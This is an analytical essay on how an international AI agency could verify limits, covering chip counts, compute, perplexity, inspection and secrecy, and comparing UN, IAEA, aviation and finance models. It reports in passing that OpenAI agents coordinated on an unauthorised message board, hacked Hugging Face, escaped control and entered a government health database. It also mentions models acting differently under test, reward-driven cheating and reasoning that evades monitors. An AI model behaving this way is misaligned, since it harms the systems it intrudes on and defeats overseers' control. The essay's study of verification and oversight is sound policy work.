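Suppose a state joins an AI agency, declares 500,000 advanced chips in its civil data centres, and then secretly moves 50,000 of them to an army base. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations (FLOP) a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, the 50,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^19 a second. They would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

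If the agency's rules covered only civil AI, moving the chips without reporting it might be a breach, but training the model would not be. If the rules covered every large training run, the project would be illegal. Inspectors who counted the chips once a year would probably arrive too late, but monthly counts would give them a fair chance of noticing the loss during training.

They would then ask to see the base, and the state could refuse, as North Korea did. The agency could report the refusal to the Security Council. If the state were the United States or China, it could veto any penalty. The Council could act against a smaller state, though probably not within 58 days. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, and the IAEA's board did not report the country to the Council until February 2006. The state could also leave the agreement. The NPT requires three months' notice,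 which is longer than the training run.

Belfield's chip agreement would allow a faster penalty, because exporters could stop deliveries without waiting for the Council. Stopping deliveries would hurt a state that needed new chips every few years, but the state would keep the 50,000 chips at the base and the finished model.

A government that changes its mind about nuclear weapons can hand over its nuclear material. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and IAEA inspectors later checked its production records against the material that remained. But no inspector could confirm that a state had deleted every copy of an AI model, because a copy fits on a few hard drives.

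An agency that could not force entry could still be worth having if it gave warning early enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings about North Korea helped bring about a 1994 deal that froze the country's known plutonium production for eight years. A similar warning about missing chips could give other governments time to negotiate or prepare their defences, but it would be most valuable in the first 58 days, before there was a model to copy.

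## What an international agency would have to measure and inspect

IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki asked for an agency able to slow AI development, which would need a similar quantity that governments could limit and outsiders could check. The main candidates are the amount of computation a developer uses for training, a model's test results, and how accurately the model predicts text.

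### Training computation

Computation leaves the most physical evidence. Developers rarely keep chips fully busy, so a chip that can do 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second might run at 40% use and do 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 289 days.

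The table assumes that each chip costs $30,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Training run | Chips | Time | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts | $3 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts | $300 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts | $300 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 289 days | 1.4 megawatts | $30 million |

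Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the 140-megawatt site. It needs a major connection to the grid, satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, and its chips come from very few sellers. A 14-megawatt site looks like many ordinary data centres, and 1.4 megawatts is about what a large hospital uses. A lower limit therefore covers more models but is harder to enforce. A developer could also divide a run among ten sites of 10,000 chips each, none of which would stand out. The run would still take about a month if the connections between the sites were fast enough.

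Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they leave no physical evidence to photograph. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less, including models that advanced the frontier. The article adds that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. An international limit at that level would not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, however well inspectors enforced it.

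A limit on single runs also doesn't cover most of what developers do with their chips. After pretraining, the initial training on text, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and behaving as they want. They also run experiments and generate training data. A company with a million of the chips in the example could do about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year, enough for more than 100 runs of 10^26 operations each.

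One remedy is to limit the total computing that a company uses to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition of this work. Restricting the work it covers should slow progress, companies should not be able to escape the limit by relabelling their work, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify activities. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but the company would then have to cut its safety research too. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some safety and product work, but when in doubt they would rather count harmless work than miss work that matters. An inspector would then have to find out what a chip was doing, which is much harder than finding out whether it was running.

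### Tested capability

A limit based on test results comes closer to what governments worry about, because it counts progress from any source. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's internal version of this index, the company's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. An agency that tested only released models would have missed that difference of nearly seven points, which is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

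A limit based on test scores can't be checked before a model exists. Unless inspectors tested the model repeatedly during training, a developer would learn that it had crossed the limit only after doing so. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In its published comparison, Anthropic ran its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so the results aren't quite comparable. Rival governments would constantly argue about such settings.

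Tests also become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the independent evaluator METR, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores stop rising, and people have to write and agree on harder tasks. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

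### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower is better. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.83. The model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss".

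Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published perplexity scores for the company's models on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was choosing among the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model among about 2.1.

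The measure is useful to a regulator because it summarizes broad ability in one number and reaches its ceiling later than ordinary tests do. A developer can also calculate it before reinforcement learning, when a model may have abilities that nobody has thought to test.

But companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models each give the word "inspectors" a probability of 1/16. If one treats it as one token, its log-perplexity is 2.77. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its score is 1.39, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic sooner. An agency could solve this fairly easily by dividing by the number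 of characters instead of tokens, as long as it tested every model on the same text.

The choice of text matters too. OpenAI measured 13 models on a small sample of its own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artefact of using code, since recent models train more on it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and other material and found that the choice of text made little difference to the overall result, but it did not test OpenAI's models.

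### OpenAI's call for common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

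Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and say that OpenAI's own pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

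Constantin also notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far, but it is too harsh on Pachocki's version, in which he names a quantity and the range where he expects trouble.

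There may be little time to fill the gaps. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732. At the recent rate, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. Governments usually take much longer to negotiate arms control, so a first limit in this range would probably have to come from the companies.

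### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores, welcomed OpenAI's openness and offered to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

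| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about OpenAI's curve, which hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of the company's progress in those years.

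Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. Among the open-weight models, scores on the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same ratio held at the frontier, such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, which would still be a large effect for a single rule. Ivanov is unsure that the ratio would hold, especially once developers put all their effort into unrestricted methods.

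Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the score worse and lose almost nothing, since customers do not choose products by their perplexity. For instance, developers could change the last stage of pretraining in ways that raised perplexity without making the finished product any weaker. By contrast, a company that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

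Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. To support this, he compares four Claude models that had similar training after pretraining. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, while Fable 5.2, which had the strongest, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan admits this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so nobody can monitor it. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

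Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This proposal is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because Anthropic's released models lead OpenAI's on its own capability index, so a limit on that score would probably constrain Anthropic first. His first objection seems to rule out using perplexity alone. His second matters less if inspectors can examine how a company trained the model, but an international inspector might not get that access.

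Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any limit on the models themselves. He argues that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held, so capability could jump as soon as the limit ended or a rival stole the methods. He prefers caps on computing power, or delays before a company may use a new model.

### How inspectors could check

Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite images, energy data, customs records and whistleblowers, need no help from the country under suspicion. Others, such as visits to data centres, chip factories and developers, need its consent. The rest depend on special features in the chips.

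A register of chips is probably the best foundation. Belfield proposes first giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every change of owner and auditing a random sample, and only later building monitoring features into the chips. Sampling works well against large violations. If a state has secretly moved 50,000 of its 500,000 registered chips, inspectors who ask to see 50 chips at random have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 50 are present is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 5,000 are gone, inspectors need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance. But a register does not help with chips that smugglers kept off it, or with those that companies bought before it existed.

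Inspectors who find every chip in place still don't know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Developers could also keep records of each run, which inspectors would compare with the site's electricity use and chip capacity. A developer that declared 10^25 FLOP but had kept 100,000 chips busy for a month would have to explain why the chips could have done far more computation than it declared.

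Records are much less useful for detecting a better algorithm or a deliberately spoiled perplexity score. The people who work on the model are the most likely to know about either, so they would need a confidential way to report it to the agency, and protection from dismissal and prosecution. This would work better in some countries than in others. An engineer at a Californian company risks a lawsuit, but one at a secret military laboratory may risk prison or worse.

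In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend combining six largely independent verification methods, because every method has gaps. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. They think states could "eventually" use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, after more research and with protections against abuse of the monitoring.

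### Secrecy and espionage

An inspector with enough access to confirm that a company is keeping to a limit may also learn how to build a better model. This is a serious concern even when the company and the evaluator are both American. When METR prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. The public may accept that arrangement if it trusts METR, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept a conclusion without the evidence if it suspected Anthropic of cheating.

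Nuclear history supports the concern. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that the partners needed more trust for more complex technologies, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Inspections can also be a cover for spying. In 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

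One reply is that secrets leak anyway. Hatz's review includes Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite heavy security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. On this view, inspections would expose little that a determined government couldn't already steal. But the argument weakens as companies improve their security, which governments want them to do.

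Checks that reveal less are more promising. Under Shavit's proposal, an auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing. An agency could similarly test a model's perplexity on the company's own computers and take away only a single number. The inspector would have to bring newly written text each time, so that the company could not train on it, and make sure that the company had not substituted a weaker model.

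Some information is also less secret than companies first assume. Nathan Calvin of Encode suspected that the evidence Anthropic redacted in November included its perplexity scores. Whether or not it did, Kaplan published those scores a month later. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's figures help its competitors but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

### Which mandates an agency could enforce

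| Mandate | Could outsiders check it now? |
|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and new advanced chips | Mostly, though smuggled and older chips would be missing |
| Declare training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Partly; a run at one large site is hard to hide, but a spread-out run is not |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Yes, if the developer hands over the right model |
| Stay above an agreed perplexity | Only with access to the company's models and training records |
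| Limit all computing spent on improving models | No; there is no agreed definition and no way to see what each chip is doing |
| Stop research on better algorithms | No, except through whistleblowers and spies |

An agency could start with declarations of chips and sites, which need no new technology and would provide the baseline for every later check. It could obtain test results and perplexity scores from companies that admit embedded evaluators. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to let evaluators from several organisations monitor how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A foreign government would have to trust those evaluators or send its own.

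An agency could not yet check compliance with the mandates that would slow development most. If the United States and China agreed now to halve the computing they use to improve models, each could count the other's largest data centres from space, but neither could tell whether the chips inside were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

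## International bodies without inspectors

An inspectorate works only if states let the inspectors in, and it could not yet check compliance with the limits that would slow AI development most. Many international bodies have no inspectors for companies or laboratories. They review research, share equipment, assess national regulators or write common standards. Governments accept these bodies more easily than inspectorates, but some of them have little influence over a government that disagrees with them.

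*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for AI bodies by seven functions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlines four institutions that would cover five of those functions.

| Function | Existing example | Institution in Ho and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|
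| Scientific consensus | Climate panel (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus and norms | G7, OECD | – |
| Coordination of regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of limits | IAEA | The same organisation, if states let it monitor them |
| Stability and emergencies | Financial Stability Board | – |
| Joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project |
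| Sharing of benefits | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that could not afford it, and could require them to regulate AI properly in return. Ho and colleagues admit that the Collaborative might also spread dangerous abilities, and that many countries lack the power supply, education and local companies to make much use of a model.

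### The climate panel

The IPCC has scientists nominated by governments review published studies, and does no research itself. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, but their changes must be consistent with the scientists' full report. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

A similar body for AI would give governments an agreed account of what models can do and how dangerous they are. The main argument for it is that governments are unlikely to agree on a remedy while experts disagree about the problem. Governments also need to prepare for some dangers before anyone has seen the harm.

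The main objection to an IPCC-style panel for AI is that there isn't enough evidence to review. Maas and Villalobos cite one critic who points out that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC, and others who note that researchers often can't get the data they need on digital technology. The lack of data seems more serious, because AI research will accumulate anyway, but a panel cannot make a company hand over its test results. A panel that worked like the IPCC would also be slow. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and seven years ago OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2.

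UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI but cannot make binding rules. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It says its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

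The panel also writes short briefs on urgent subjects. In September, one brief explained how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they hacked Hugging Face in July, which was a very quick response for an international scientific body. The dialogue had less time, since its first meeting, planned for 6 and 7 July in Geneva, came only five days after the preliminary report. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

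### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, gives its member states particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. An AI version could build advanced models or only study how to make them safe.

Ho and colleagues prefer an international body that does safety research. Their AI Safety Project would have its own computing power and engineers, and agreements with leading developers would give it access to their models. The argument for it is that everyone benefits from a discovery that makes AI safer, whoever paid for it, so each company and country has a reason to spend too little on safety research.

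The main objection is that the project would need access to the models that companies guard most closely. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or learn how to rebuild it. The project might also hire safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments and point out that outsiders can run many tests without seeing the weights. Research on a model's inner workings does require the weights, but often not those of the newest model. These are good answers for much of the work, though an older model may lack the abilities that make a new one worrying.

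Other plans are more ambitious. The research group LAION called for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The chips alone would cost about $3 billion, roughly twice CERN's annual budget. Another proposal in Maas and Villalobos' review would make an international laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. That plan would need inspectors to check that nobody else was developing it.

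### Certifying countries, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that sets safety standards for its 193 member states. Its auditors check whether a country's aviation authority has adequate laws and enough trained staff, but they do not certify airlines or aircraft. Other countries can respond to a weak authority, for example by refusing to let that country's airlines open new routes.

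Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues to treat AI in the same way. Suppose Canada joined their International AI Organization. A Canadian regulator would supervise Canadian developers, and the organisation would check the regulator. If the organisation certified Canada, Canadian companies could sell their models in every member country. Members would put trade barriers on AI from uncertified countries and on any product containing such AI, wherever it was made.

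The main argument for certification is that it carries a real penalty but is not very intrusive. Foreign officials would examine the regulator's work rather than a company's models, so they would learn fewer trade secrets than IAEA-style inspectors would. Importing countries could apply the penalty themselves without waiting for the UN Security Council. Developers would want their own government to regulate well, because their exports would depend on it.

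The main objection is that the penalty also hurts the countries that impose it. If the United States stayed out, members would have to restrict ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many of their businesses use every day. Trade barriers would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download. The plan therefore seems workable only if the United States is among the founders. It would then be fairly strong, since few developers could do without the American market.

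### Standards among regulators, as in finance

The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board without a treaty in 2009, after the financial crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors use it to watch for dangers to the whole financial system and to agree on standards, which each country then puts into its own law. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, also without a treaty, to do similar work on money laundering. Its members review one another's controls and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses.

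An international AI body without inspectors could agree on minimum tests for frontier models and on which accidents developers must report. Its members could then review one another's supervision. The main argument for such a body is that it could act quickly, because the officials who write a standard will also apply it and no parliament has to ratify a treaty first. Countries outside the group may also adopt its standards. For example, the body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards has about 40 members, and some 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

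The main objection to a body like the Financial Stability Board is that a few governments write rules for everyone else. An AI version would also have less power to enforce its rules. The Board's members can give orders to banks at home, but the American and British AI institutes test models only with the developer's consent. Even if the institutes agreed on a test, only the EU's AI Office could require a developer to take it.

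These institutes already have a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Shortly before that, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) listed such institutes, or bodies like them, in seven jurisdictions: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The network has run joint tests of models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that its members could also set common standards for themselves. According to the paper, a group of American allies, mostly from the G7, would probably work faster than the usual standards bodies, but most of the institutes would first need a new mandate from their governments.

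The forum for global standards that the heads of AI companies proposed to G7 leaders in June 2026 would do similar work.

### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

In 2023 the UN secretary-general asked an advisory body of 38 experts to consider, among other things, what an international AI agency might do and how soon it could start. The final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend an agency and gave several reasons:

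- Nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.
- Member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation.
- The experts wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year, and they were "mindful of the shortcomings" of the UN system.

They also doubted that existing agencies were good models. They expected AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, to be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide. Aviation technology is well established, and people can easily tell a civil aircraft from a military one. They thought AI research needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics.

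Instead, they proposed the scientific panel, the regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries use AI, and a small office in the UN secretariat to coordinate the work. They also listed developments that might justify an agency later, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, or that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. But they warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear.

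The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 came close to meeting the first of these conditions. The first reason on the list is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024. The second reason has changed less, as the UN Security Council found in September.

### The Security Council session of September 2026

France called the meeting on 23 September, while it held the Council's presidency. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

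Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, all addressed the Council. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes Altman and Amodei at length. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and judging safeguards, quick reports of accidents, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn one another. Amodei wanted common tests and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

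Most of this resembles the work of financial regulators more than that of the IAEA. Both men wanted countries to be able to verify one another's commitments, but neither asked in these remarks for a new agency to do it.

The governments disagreed. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. Russia's representative said each state should decide for itself how people keep control of AI, and that any talks should proceed by consensus. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the UK would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

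### The American objections

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global structure. He told the Council that worries about control did not justify pausing or constraining AI development, and that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump said the United States "rejects" global control of AI, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

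Kratsios had already argued before the Council a year earlier that sovereign nations, not international bureaucracies, should decide about AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against appointing the scientific panel's members, although the panel has no power over anyone.

It is reasonable to worry that a panel that only writes reports could gain stronger powers over time. The IAEA's inspections became much more intrusive over 40 years, and the UN's advisers said their modest proposals might one day lead to an agency with enforcement powers. But governments can refuse each new step, as several have refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol, so this worry is a weak reason to oppose the panel.

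The offer to share the benefits may make a country that buys American AI richer, but it gives that country no say over a model whose failure could harm it. Kratsios's first point, that the risks do not justify constraints, is a judgement about evidence, and the heads of two leading American developers contradicted it at the same meeting.

The United States does not reject every international arrangement. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. Washington also uses export controls to influence which countries can build large data centres. It seems to object mainly to bodies in which other countries could help decide what American companies may do.

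### China's proposed organisation

China takes nearly the opposite position in public. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and presented it largely as a way to help developing countries share in the technology. The organization was still a proposal that November, when the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) listed it among China's contributions to AI governance.

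The same report, by a group with Chinese and British leaders, argues for a global system centred on the UN. It says export controls and "technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation. China has an interest in this argument, because American controls restrict the chips it can buy. But the argument may appeal to other countries that cannot get enough chips.

### Who would have a say

A fast, expert body still lacks legitimacy if the people who have to live with its decisions have no good reason to accept them. The UN's advisers thought it "deeply unfair" to leave AI governance to a few developers and the countries that host them, because most people would have no say in a technology that will affect them.

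| | Who takes part | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led body | The United States, its allies and probably the leading developers | Quick decisions by governments that already test models | The consent of China and most developing countries |
| Chinese-led body | China and the states that accept its invitation, probably many developing ones | Quick decisions, and attention to countries that want access to AI | American participation, and with it most of the frontier developers |
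| UN body | Nearly every state | The widest consent | Speed, and perhaps any rule that a great power dislikes |

The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. The institutes' network is a little broader, but Kenya was the only African country among its ten founding members, and none was from Latin America. But the few countries with the most computing power could do the most to reduce the danger. The United States and China together host 49 of the world's 101 public cloud regions with AI chips, according to figures Gomes cites. Rules that both accepted would cover most frontier development even if no other country did.

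Belfield makes a more modest case for American leadership. Under this plan, the United States, its allies and their companies would pool their largest training runs in one secure project, and would seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Belfield thinks this could be more legitimate than leaving the most powerful AI to a technology company or a single state. That is probably true, but a country outside the alliance would have no more say over the joint project than it has over OpenAI.

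UN membership doesn't guarantee an equal voice. Maas and Villalobos describe a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries get a seat but not the money or expertise to use it. When the UN's advisers surveyed 348 experts on AI risk, half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes only about 15% of UN member states.

Legitimacy also depends on whether the experts are independent. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not prove the panel's findings wrong, and many people who understand frontier models have received money from the industry or its backers. But a panel with no power depends entirely on trust, so it has more reason than most to publish its members' interests and keep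 members from working on chapters that affect their funders.

Consent also has practical value, because a government that helped write a rule is more likely to enforce it, report an accident honestly or search a port for smuggled chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might deal with urgent risks first, but warn that it may struggle to recruit other countries later. How much that matters depends on what the group does. A few institutes can agree on a test for biological weapons without other countries' consent, because the test takes nothing away from them. If the same group decided who could buy advanced chips, it would restrict countries that had never agreed to its rules and give them good reason to turn to China.

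The British plan for the G20 is a compromise between these forms. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union, and its members account for most of the world's population. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block a common standard there as easily as at the Security Council. A narrow agreement that requires the great powers to give up little, such as the ban Amodei proposes on using AI to make biological weapons, has the best chance of being adopted.
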